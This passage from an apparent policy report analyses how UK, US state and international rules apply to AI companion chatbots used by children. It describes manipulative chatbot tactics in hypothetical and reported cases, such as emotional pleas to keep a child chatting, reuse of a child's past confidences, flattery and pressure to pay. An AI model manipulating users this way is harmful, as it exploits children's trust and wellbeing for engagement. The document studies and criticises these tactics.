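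- **England and Northern Ireland** have not incorporated it. Courts may use it to help interpret other laws, but a child can't normally bring a case on the Convention alone.

The Committee's guidance can still influence binding law. *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25* (Sylwander, 2026) traces what the comment changed in five years, drawing on UN resolutions, regional policies, national laws, academic research and consultations with experts. In Brazil, one of the clearest examples, a 2024 resolution and a 2025 statute on children's digital rights both cite the comment. They put child rights impact assessments and restrictions on profiling and targeted advertising into binding law. Australia's online safety regulator relies on the comment in its guidance on age checks and privacy. By 2025, every country review by the Committee dealt substantively with children's rights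 online.

Sylwander describes the comment's impact as "neither uniform nor complete". Governments often accept its authority in principle but resist it when it would create enforceable duties for companies, and these duties matter most for companions. An earlier analysis of the Committee's country reviews similarly found more progress on online protection and data governance than on corporate accountability, impact assessments and remedies.

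The review has some weaknesses as evidence. The 5Rights Foundation funded it and is one of the organisations that Sylwander credits with spreading the comment's influence. It is also hard to show that the comment led to a particular law. For example, Indonesia's 2025 regulation on protecting children online mirrors the comment's standards but also drew on rules from the UK, Ireland and the EU. The review traces changes in laws and institutions, so it can't show whether companies now treat children better.

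In the UK, the best interests principle applies to AI companion companies mainly through data protection law and the Children's Code, which a regulator enforces.

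## The UK Children's Code and its rule on nudge techniques

The Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, sets 15 standards for online services that children in the UK are likely to use. Its rule on nudge techniques, Standard 13, covers only nudges to give up personal data or privacy, not nudges to stay online. A message from an AI companion urging a child to stay falls mainly under Standard 5, which applies only if the company uses the child's personal data to keep the child there.

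### The Code's legal force

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner to write a code on age-appropriate design. The code came into force on 2 September 2020, according to EdLaw's *ICO Children's Code*, and companies then had 12 months to adapt their services.

Departing from the Code isn't in itself illegal. The Information Commissioner wrote in the foreword to the final text, *Age appropriate design*, that the standards "do not ban or specifically prescribe". The ICO's *Consultation on Age appropriate design* (2020), which summarises responses to the draft, explains that enforcement requires a breach of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) or of the rules on cookies and electronic marketing. But the ICO and the courts must take the Code into account, so a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it treats children's data fairly. Lord Ashton,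 a minister, told the House of Lords in 2017 that such a company would be taking "a significant legal risk". The ICO can issue warnings, order a company to stop using data, or fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or a fixed maximum, whichever is higher.

Most of the Code explains what the UK GDPR's fairness requirement means for children. Article 5 requires companies to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Processing includes almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, such as storing it or having a language model read it. The ICO can't act on a manipulative design under the Code unless the design involves personal data.

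### When the Code covers a companion app

The Code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", defined as anyone under 18. Some respondents to the consultation wanted narrower wording, such as "services directed at children". The ICO answered that Parliament had chosen the wider phrase because child protection rules abroad that covered only services designed for children had left a gap. The ICO interprets "likely" as more probable than not. The Code covers free services that earn money from advertising, as well as foreign companies that offer their services to people in the UK.

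Popular general assistants clearly meet this test, since Ofcom found that about eight in ten UK children use chatbots. Whether a smaller companion app meets it depends on the app's own audience. If anyone can enter the app by typing a birth year, the company will struggle to argue that children are unlikely to use it.

An "18+" label can even make the company's position worse. The Code lets companies either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the standards to everyone. In its 2026 submission to the government, *Information Commissioner's response to 'Growing up in the online world'*, the ICO adds that a service has no lawful basis for using the data of children below its own minimum age. The ICO has fined Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, the owner of the image site Imgur, £247,590 for failing to keep out children under 13, according to Biometric Update's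 *UK ICO wants platforms to go further on age assurance*. Reddit has appealed. By the same reasoning, a companion app whose terms admit only adults has no lawful basis for storing a 14-year-old's chats. The ICO doesn't seem to have used this argument against a companion app yet.

The ICO's consultation draft, *Age appropriate design* (2019), excludes services that specifically offer children counselling but covers general wellbeing apps, so a companion isn't exempt from the Code simply because it promises to improve a child's mood. The draft also covers a talking teddy bear that sends a child's words to the company's servers, but not an electronic toy that keeps all its data on the device.

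### What Standard 13 prohibits

The rule in the ICO's *Nudge techniques* bars companies from nudging children into giving up "unnecessary" personal data or switching off settings that protect their privacy.

A nudge technique is a design feature that leads users towards the choice the designer prefers. The ICO's examples all involve options on a screen, such as a large green "yes" beside a small "no", more attractive wording for one option, or a process that takes one click to choose low privacy and six to choose high privacy.

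The sign-up screen for a companion called Mia might offer "Let Mia get to know you" on a bright button, with "Keep Mia a stranger" in small grey letters underneath. If the bright button turns off a privacy setting that deletes old chats, the screen very likely breaks Standard 13. A message from Mia telling a child that she would feel closer to them if they shared their location very likely breaks it too. The ICO tells companies not to exploit "unconscious psychological processes" to get data, and one of its examples is "human affirmation needs", the need for other people's approval.

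That phrase fits companions well, but Standard 13 only bars companies from exploiting those needs "to this end", meaning to get more personal data or weaker privacy settings. It therefore stops a company from using the girl's wish to be liked to get her location, but not from using that wish to keep her talking.

The ICO also warns against nudging children to lie about their age, for example with a sign-up form that has an older age range already selected. It recommends some other nudges, which for ages 13 to 15 include prompts to take breaks, pause and save buttons, and pointers to parents and other support. Companies may choose other methods, so an app doesn't violate the rule just because it never suggests a break.

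### How the ICO dropped the words "extend use"

The belief that the rule covers time spent online was correct for the draft that the ICO published on 15 April 2019. In that draft, the rule on nudges was number 12 of 16 standards, and it also barred nudging children to "extend use" ("extend their use" in the draft's summary).

| Subject | 2019 draft, Standard 12 | Final Code, Standard 13 |
|---|---|---|
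| Nudges to provide unnecessary personal data | Barred | Barred |
| Nudges to turn off privacy protections | Barred | Barred |
| Nudges to keep using the service | Barred | Not covered |
| Reward loops, such as streaks | Barred if they keep children engaged so that the service can collect more data | Not covered; Standard 5 deals with those that use personal data |
| Economic exploitation | Named as a right that such techniques may violate | Not mentioned |

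The ICO received more than 450 written responses to the draft. Many respondents supported the nudge standard, but others argued that the ICO was regulating children's wellbeing when its job was data protection. Some said the rule would force a radical redesign of their services and stop them from reminding users about unfinished purchases. Some defended "likes" as a form of expression that helps children gain confidence.

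In its summary of the responses, dated 17 January 2020, the ICO said it had clarified that the Code "is concerned with nudges related to the use of personal data". The passage on strategies for extending engagement now covered only strategies that rely on personal data, and had moved to the standard on detrimental use of data, which became Standard 5. The summary uses the draft's numbering, in which nudges are Standard 12 and detrimental use is Standard 4.

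The objection about remit was serious because the ICO enforces data protection law, and a general ban on prolonging use could have been challenged in court. But the change replaced a simple prohibition with a test that has several conditions. The ICO still lists protection from economic exploitation among the Code's aims, although it removed the sentence that linked that aim to keeping children online.

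### Standard 5 and features that make it hard to leave

The ICO's *Detrimental use of data* tells companies not to use children's personal data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or in ways that go against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. It describes reward loops, endless scrolling, notifications and autoplay as "sticky" features. Companies may use versions of these features that don't rely on personal data, or versions that children can easily stop using without feeling pressured or disadvantaged.

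A feature is likely to breach the fairness rule if it meets both parts of the test:

- It is data-driven, meaning that it uses the child's personal data.
- It makes it difficult for the child to disengage, for example by exploiting peer pressure or the pleasure of anticipating a reward.

The ICO doesn't have to prove that such a feature has harmed anyone. It says it isn't an expert on children's health and relies on advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers. The officers called for more research on screen use and recommended that technology companies meanwhile take a precautionary approach and "remove addictive capabilities". When some respondents to the consultation objected to restricting features without evidence of harm, the ICO answered that precaution is justified when official advice recommends it.

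This precautionary basis makes Standard 5 useful for companions, since there are no long trials on children. It may also be open to challenge, because the medical advice dealt with screen-based activities and predates today's companions. A company could argue that the advice wasn't written with conversation in mind. That argument seems weak, because a chat that a child can't easily leave is a screen-based activity with an "addictive capability" in the ordinary sense of the words.

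The ICO makes four recommendations, which carry over to companions fairly easily:

1. **Don't use personal data to reward children for staying.** The ICO's example is a personalised advantage in a game in return for longer play. A companion app might unlock new affection after an hour's chat.
2. **Present the choice to continue neutrally, without suggesting that the child will lose out by stopping.** "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" suggests exactly that.
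3. **Don't use personal data to extend use automatically.** When a story ends, the app shouldn't start another one based on the child's interests unless she asks for it.
4. **Let children take breaks without losing progress.** A companion app could save the scene and leave the girl's relationship level unchanged.

The ICO said after the consultation that it would judge companies against the headline standards and that the rest of the Code is explanation. Standard 5's headline is about the use of children's personal data, so the second recommendation may not cover every plea to stay, even though it doesn't mention personal data.

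Standard 5 also draws on rules about selling, including the advertising code's rules against putting unfair pressure on children and the official principles for online games, which cover direct appeals to children to buy. If Leo's plea above the $2.99 button used what the boy had said about eating lunch alone, the app would probably breach Standard 5 on this ground too.

### A goodbye that uses yesterday's confidence

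Standard 1 adds a more general duty for companies to make the child's best interests a primary consideration when they design a service. Article 3 of the UN Convention doesn't clearly bind ordinary companies, but the ICO's *Best interests of the child* addresses them directly. They may pursue commercial interests, but the ICO thinks these are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. When companies use personal data, they should consider how to protect children from commercial exploitation and support their health and development.

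Suppose the 13-year-old told Mia yesterday how she felt when Ella walked off and left her alone at lunch, and the app saved a note of it. Tonight the girl types that she has to sleep, and the app uses the note in Mia's reply: "Please stay. You told me how awful it felt when Ella walked off. Don't do that to me."

| Standard | What the ICO would ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, best interests | Did the company give her interests priority when it decided how to use the note? | No, because the note helps to keep her awake |
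| 5, detrimental use | Does the app use her data to make leaving difficult? | Yes, and this is the strongest ground |
| 12, profiling | Does the app analyse or predict something about her, and did she switch that on? | It depends on how the app produced the reply |
| 13, nudge techniques | Does the reply lead her to provide unnecessary data or weaken her privacy? | Not by itself |

The ICO describes an acceptable feature as one that a child can leave without feeling pressured, but this reply turns the worst moment of the girl's week into a reason to stay. That weakens the defence the company could offer under Standard 5, that one sentence doesn't make leaving difficult because she can close the app. The defence would be weaker still if the company had tested such replies and seen that they prolonged chats.

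Standard 12 is harder to apply. The ICO's *Profiling* uses the legal definition, which covers automated processing that evaluates people, for example by analysing or predicting their behaviour. Saving what the girl said about Ella and repeating it may not count as profiling. Using a reward model to predict from her messages which reply will keep her talking fits the definition much better.

Profiling has to be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason to switch it on. A separate exception covers profiling that is essential to the core service, but the ICO interprets this narrowly as "completely intrinsic to the service". The company could reasonably argue that a companion needs to remember its user, though an app can hold a conversation without remembering earlier ones. The same argument is weak for predicting what will keep a child up, because the child could chat perfectly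 well without those predictions. The app would also need a separate setting for each kind of profiling, since the ICO doesn't accept "providing a personalised service" as a specific purpose.

When profiling is switched on, the company still has to protect the child from harmful effects. The ICO's list of potentially harmful material includes "timed notifications that respond to inactivity". A notification that a character is growing impatient, sent because the child has stopped replying, fits that description closely.

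### The same plea without the personal data

Taking personal data out of Mia's reply is difficult. Even if the app deletes the note about Ella, the model may still write a plea based on tonight's conversation, which is also personal data because the app links it to the girl's account. The ICO could reasonably argue that this plea is data-driven too. The company would answer that a chatbot has to read a message to reply to it, and that reading a goodbye is different from exploiting a secret. No published decision settles this question.

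Now suppose the app shows everyone the same sentence when they tap the exit button: "Don't go, I get so lonely without you." Standard 5 no longer seems to apply, because the sentence doesn't use any of the data the app holds about the girl. Neither does Standard 12, because the app predicts nothing, or Standard 13, because the sentence asks for no data. Standard 1 refers to design in general, but its practical guidance is about how companies use personal data, and the ICO would still need a breach of data protection law to act.

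The plea fails the earlier test for manipulation whether or not it mentions Ella, and it may work nearly as well without the mention. In the farewell experiment, the hook that kept adults longest was a promise of one more thing to say, which can be used without knowing anything about the person leaving. A company could therefore give up only the most intrusive tactics and keep a very effective one. The next section covers the UK's 2026 measures on chatbots, which are separate from the Code.

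In practice, the gap is smaller for language models than for older apps because most companions generate each reply from the conversation. It is largest for scripted messages, animations such as a robot's scared face, and toys that never send data to a company.

### Whether asking for confidences is a nudge

A companion's intimacy could itself be considered a nudge technique, which would bring far more of its behaviour under Standard 13. If the girl answers one of Mia's invented confidences with a real one, her answer is personal data. On this argument, the exchange is a design feature that uses her need for affirmation to lead her to provide that data.

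The ICO's explanation of the standard gives this some support. One of the ICO's concerns is that nudges lead people to provide "more personal data than they would otherwise volunteer", and an invented confession can easily have that effect.

The main obstacle is the word "unnecessary". A child who wants to talk about a bad day has to describe it, and a company can say that it needs the description to respond. Standard 8, on data minimisation, helps because it limits collection to the data needed to provide the parts of the service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged". If the girl brings up Ella, a question about what happened is probably necessary, but Mia doesn't need to ask what the girl is most ashamed of to tell her a ghost story.

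The argument is much weaker when applied to every plea to stay, on the grounds that a longer chat produces more data. The 2019 draft included this reasoning in its description of reward loops, which it said keep users engaged, "allowing the online service to collect more personal data". The ICO then removed that passage from the nudge standard, so it is hard to argue that the standard still applies on those grounds.

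Standard 13 therefore probably covers a companion that tries to get secrets, photos or the name of a school from a child when the conversation doesn't need them, but probably not one that only says "please stay". Neither the ICO nor a court seems to have ruled on this interpretation.

### The investigation into Snapchat's My AI

The ICO's best-documented chatbot case involved My AI, which Snap launched for paying UK subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of its daily users were aged 13 to 17. Snap called it an "AI best friend" in an internal document. My AI keeps summaries of earlier conversations, and Snap searches users' messages for signs that they want to buy something so it can show them relevant advertisements.

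The main issue in the case was Snap's data protection impact assessment, which a company must write before it starts any high-risk use of personal data. Snap's first four versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high", according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before going ahead, and Snap had not. Snap said that its real conclusion had been "medium" and that staff had repeated a recording error in each version. The ICO noted that an important mistake had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process that Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation, which a senior executive had supported in a signed statement.

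In October 2023, the ICO announced a provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of My AI, particularly to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). The proposed order would have made Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until it produced an acceptable assessment.

Snap submitted a fifth version the following month. It examined the risks to teenagers under each of the Code's 15 standards, including the risk that they might overshare and rely too much on My AI for emotional support, which could lead to isolation or loneliness. Snap's safeguards included telling the model when a user was under 18, letting parents see whether their teenager used My AI, and later letting parents turn it off. In December 2023, Snap also revised the notice users see when they first open My AI. Earlier that year, it had removed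 a warning against sharing sensitive information.

The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. Its director Stephen Almond said the investigation should be "a warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). The ICO concluded that Snap had now assessed the risks properly, but expressly made no findings on whether the rest of My AI's data use was lawful. It therefore never decided whether a chatbot that presents itself as a best friend complies with Standard 5 or Standard 13.

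The decision also left open whether chatbots lead people to reveal more personal information. Snap had concluded in its assessment that users would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine, but had also warned that teenagers might overshare. Both could be true if teenagers differ from other users, but the ICO endorsed neither statement.

### What the ICO has done about chatbots since

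The ICO seems to have taken no public action against a dedicated companion app. It is investigating xAI's chatbot Grok, and SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* reports that the regulator named synthetic or manipulated images as an example of high-risk processing. In October 2026, the ICO said that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

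The ICO's next steps may matter more for companions. *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the ICO is interested in how chatbots gather and use individuals' data over time, which is how Mia comes to know about Ella. The ICO is also writing a statutory code on AI, which will include good practice on children's data.

Meanwhile, Parliament has put part of the Children's Code's approach into the law itself. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends Article 25 of the UK GDPR, as DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) explains. Since 5 February 2026, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses, services that children are likely to use have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they choose their technical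 and organisational measures. A legal summary on Mondaq lists three such matters:

- how the service can best protect and support children
- the specific protection that children's data merits, because children may be less aware of risks and of their rights
- children's different needs at different ages and stages of development

A company that designs a companion without considering its child users may now breach this duty directly, so the ICO wouldn't have to rely only on the broad idea of fairness. But a duty to take something into account leaves the company a lot of discretion, and this one still concerns the processing of personal data. The Act doesn't restore the words "extend use". In guidance updated in May 2026, the ICO said a company that follows the Children's Code will probably meet the new duty.

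The ICO plans to revise the Code and could use the revision to clarify whether a chatbot's message urging a child to stay counts as data-driven when the message draws only on the current conversation.

### The criticism from 5Rights and the ICO's explanation

In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, the charity 5Rights Foundation argues that the existing Code can prevent AI services from profiling and manipulating children or encouraging emotional dependence, but only if companies follow all 15 standards. It calls the ICO's enforcement "piecemeal" and says that no service has achieved full compliance. It cites an ICO progress update from December 2025 in which, it says, the regulator had not confirmed any service as fully compliant. The lack of confirmation does not prove that no service complies, but it does mean that parents have no confirmed example to rely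 on.

The charity had made a similar complaint a year earlier. The ICO's strategy concentrated on social media and video platforms, and 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights response to the 2024-25 Age Appropriate Design Code Strategy* (2024) pointed out that default privacy settings and limits on profiling matter just as much on other services. A strategy with that focus can miss companion apps, for example.

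The ICO doesn't seem to have directly answered the charity's criticism about AI. Its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) says that improvements made since April 2024 have affected more than three million child users on several platforms. In its 2026 submission to the government, the ICO explains the slow pace more generally. It says that it regulates the whole economy, so it puts the most harmful cases first, and that appeals take up much of its time and money. After social media and video, its next priority is mobile games.

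The ICO's investigation into TikTok shows how slow enforcement can be. In March 2025, the ICO began examining how TikTok uses children's data to recommend content. Standard 5 raises similar questions about companions. The ICO formally demanded information, and TikTok appealed on the grounds that the demand covered data used for artistic, academic, literary and journalistic purposes. TikTok doesn't have to hand over the information while the appeal continues. A companion company could try the same argument by describing its characters as interactive fiction.

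The ICO wants the government to change the appeals process so that companies can no longer reopen the full merits of a demand for information, and so that appeals against fines and enforcement orders start in a higher tribunal. These changes would shorten cases, but they wouldn't address the charity's complaint that the ICO checks too few services against too few of the standards. That depends on what the ICO chooses to investigate.

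## Laws that restrict companion features for minors

The Children's Code does little about a chatbot's scripted plea if it uses no personal data, because the ICO can act only on breaches of data protection law. Since 2025, several governments have written rules specifically for chatbots. New York limits what a chatbot may say to a child, and California mainly tells companies how to assess and reduce risks. The UK is deciding which chatbots children may use and is requiring breaks.

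### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to under-18s. Few people would defend some of them, such as promoting suicide, producing sexually explicit material or encouraging a child to keep chats secret. Six others are central to companionship. The chatbot may not:

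- suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions"
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
- flatter the user
- ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response
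- use what the user disclosed about their health, well-being or personal matters "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session"

A chatbot could hardly play Mia under these rules, though it could probably still help the girl write a story about her. Mia's line about waiting all day claims a feeling and makes an emotional appeal, as does the scripted line "Don't go, I get so lonely without you", which seems to fall outside the Children's Code. A user's request is no excuse under the law, which settles the earlier question about the 16-year-old who asks for a jealous vampire.

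The law is weaker on tactics that don't involve feelings. In the farewell experiment, the most effective tactic was for the chatbot to hint that it had one more thing to say. A chatbot that does this doesn't claim an emotion, so the state would have to argue that the hint is an emotional appeal. The law also bars outputs that "optimize user engagement", but only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails, which companies mostly write themselves. A company could still train a chatbot to prolong conversations.

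The law applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts its replies, so it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and technical tools that can't discuss other subjects, as well as systems that businesses use internally. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, notes that legislators wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James. A court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

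### Three objections to the New York law

The objection to the memory rule is that it can make a chatbot less safe. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US data protection nonprofit. A child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what the child said earlier to warn them.

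A more serious case would be a child who says she wants to die and the next day asks a question that is alarming only because of what she said before. S9051B leaves in place New York's 2025 companion law, which requires protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company could argue that the 2025 law allows it to remember a crisis, but S9051B contains no such exception.

Supporters can reply that the rule stops Mia from using what the girl said about Ella to keep her in the chat. The rule also covers only information from the user, so a chatbot could probably use an allergy that a parent had entered in the settings. But a child's safety shouldn't depend on a parent doing that. California's definition of conversational memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", and New York could adopt the same exception without weakening its rule much.

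The law's wording is also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Brinsa gives the forum's example of a chatbot that replies to a child's confidence by expressing pride in the child for sharing it. It is unclear whether the law would ban that reply as flattery or allow it as support. The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), restricted flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, but the final law has no such limit.

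Vague rules matter more here because the law covers a feature that produces a banned output "at any point" in an interaction. Language models are partly random, so even a well-behaved one will sometimes flatter somebody. Suppose that 100,000 teenagers in New York each receive 30 replies a day and that one reply in 10,000 is flattering:

100,000 × 30 ÷ 10,000 = 300 flattering replies a day

If a court counted each reply as a violation and imposed the maximum penalty of $25,000, the company would owe $7.5 million a day. That is very unlikely, since a court could impose less and the attorney general chooses which cases to bring. She can also issue rules that explain what counts as flattery. Until she does, cautious companies may make their chatbots colder than the law requires.

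The third objection is that protecting children means checking everyone's age. A company may offer the restricted features only to users it has established are adults, and it can't just take their word for it. It must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must also delete the information immediately afterwards unless another law requires keeping it. These safeguards reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. An adult who refuses the check can still use the child's version, which should be good enough for most homework and recipes but not for companionship.

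Asking users to type their birth date has kept few children out of companion apps, so a law that does not require proper age checks protects mainly children who give their real age. The case for checks is strongest for romantic and emotional features, and much weaker for a chatbot that offers an opinion about a film.

### California's first law and its three-hour reminder

SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), is one of two laws on companions that California has passed. It requires companies to prevent chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide and to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, and remind the minor to take a break "at least every three hours" during continued use. Anyone injured by a violation can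 sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The core duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A child would need to chat for three hours to see the break reminder, so the girl in the bedtime case would probably never get one.

### California's second law regulates the company's process

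Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company must assess the risks to children, document how it tested for them and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" them. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing 14 listed things. The table compares this list and the law's other main rules with New York's.

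| Subject | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | Banned, even for a fictional character | Reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Friendship and romance | No suggestion of a personal relationship | Measures against romance and claims of a "special or unique relationship" |
| Flattery | Banned | Measures against praise "disproportionate to the context" |
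| Pleas to stay | Banned if they are emotional appeals | Measures against discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
| Pressure to pay | No separate rule | Measures against purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" |
| Memory | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions | Off by default, and only a parent can change this |
| Notifications | No separate rule | Off by default, and only a parent can change this |
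| Time | No limit | One hour per session and two hours per day by default |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |

California's list fits the tactics documented in companion apps more closely. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" discourages a child from leaving, whether or not the companion claims to feel anything. Leo's plea above the $2.99 button suggests that the boy must pay to keep Leo company. However, the rule on purchases would not cover a pitch that only makes the boy curious.

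The rule against discouraging breaks matters more than the one-hour daily limit for a child who keeps chatting for an extra twenty minutes at bedtime. The limit covers only chatbots from the same company, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app. If a child's account isn't linked to a parent's, nobody can change the defaults.

California also bars companies from selling children's data, using it to target advertisements or using it for any purpose beyond what is necessary to provide the service, keep users safe or comply with the law. The last restriction could matter more than the list of banned behaviours, because a company doesn't need to train a reward model on children's chats to provide a chatbot. If courts agree, the clause would restrict engagement optimization itself. But a company could argue that training is part of maintaining the product, and the law doesn't mention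 training. The law still allows labelled advertisements based on interests a child mentions in the current session, such as one for boots if the child says she wants new ones.

Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must have an independent auditor check their compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Smaller companies are exempt from audits until 2032 but must still meet the other duties. The exemption probably covers nearly every specialist companion company, since Appfigures projected that all the companion products it counted would together earn far less than $500 million in 2025. The first audits will therefore mostly cover companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta, although the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes were on PolyBuzz and Talkie.

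The exemption addresses one criticism from industry. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records complaints that the bill overlapped with other laws and would be expensive for start-ups. The final text also lets companies reuse assessments and audits done under similar laws.

Child safety advocates have more reason to object to the phrase "reasonable measures". A company could document its tests, add a filter and still release a chatbot that pleads with some children. An earlier draft would have required companies to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let children seek punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026). Legislators removed both provisions. Children and parents can still sue, but only for actual harm. Emotional harm must be serious and financial harm must exceed $1,000, so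 the boy who bought $2.99 worth of messages couldn't recover his money this way. The best defence of California's approach is that no developer can control every reply, and a company that has to test its product may find problems that a ban alone wouldn't reveal.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules start in July, so the state may require no break reminders for children in the first half of 2027.

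### What the other states require

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The count includes SB 243 and New York's 2025 law but predates SB 1119 and S9051B. All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. They differ more in their rules on engagement and manipulation.

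| State | Rules on engagement and manipulation of minors |
|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia | Generally reasonable measures against engagement rewards and emotional manipulation; companies must also estimate users' ages, in Georgia only where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
| Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Generally similar measures, mostly when the company knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor |
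| Connecticut | A company may not offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that it can engage in listed harmful interactions |
| Rhode Island | No additional duties for minors |

Hawaii's law is already in force, and the others in the table take effect in 2027. "Generally" is a simplification, because some details differ within each row.

The rules on rewards fill a gap in the New York and California laws, neither of which clearly bans points or streaks. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* describes Georgia's SB 540 and several similar laws as trying to prevent reward and affirmation systems designed to maximize engagement. Even the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that argues against bans, accepts in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that daily log-in rewards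 and random tokens take advantage of children's inability to recognize manipulation.

Connecticut's rule is the strictest in the table because it depends on what a companion is capable of doing, and almost any language model can flatter or plead in some circumstances. A company may find it safer to exclude minors than to argue about what was foreseeable.

Critics often complain that there are too many different laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. A small company may struggle to follow them all, but it could build one version for minors that satisfies the strictest states.

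MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that New York legislators have also passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys for children while a task force studies how the toys affect development. The moratorium would cover products like the Miko robot.

### Whether these laws violate free speech

Technology companies and civil liberties groups argue that the US laws violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that states including California, Utah and Texas tried to regulate social media in similar ways, and that courts blocked several of those laws. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's law could also force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

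The objection is strongest against New York's ban on personal opinions. A teenager who asks a chatbot whether a poem is any good wants an opinion, and the state would have to justify preventing the chatbot from giving one. It is weaker against rules on deception and selling, because states already stop businesses from misleading customers. A chatbot's sincere claim to a child that it is human, or that it will be lonely unless she pays, is close to ordinary consumer deception.

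The legal status of a chatbot's replies is unsettled. In 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. That decision helps states defend age checks for sexual chatbots, but it may not protect New York's broader rule, because a general assistant also offers speech that minors have a right to receive.

Under both the New York and California laws, if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force. A court could therefore strike down New York's rule on opinions and leave in place its rule against claiming human emotions.

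### The UK's limits on access and time

The UK government set out its main decisions in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to a public consultation with more than 116,000 respondents. The government will bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, and it will stop other chatbots from offering children sexually explicit features or sexual role-play. It announced these rules in June 2026 and added in July that chatbots must introduce regular breaks for everyone under 18.

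The government hasn't decided how long or how frequent the breaks will be. It plans to consult experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner. The rules will exempt chatbots that businesses typically use for their own work or for customer service, and regulations will define which other chatbots are covered.

In the main consultation, 80% of respondents also saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. Of those young people, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. People chose to respond, so these figures don't represent the whole population. The government didn't propose a general rule against chatbots simulating friendship or pleading with users to stay. It cited some benefits of human-like chatbots under supervision, such as practising a foreign language.

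A mandatory break is stronger than a reminder because the chat has to stop. But depending on how the regulations define a break, Mia might still plead just before it starts and send a notification when it ends.

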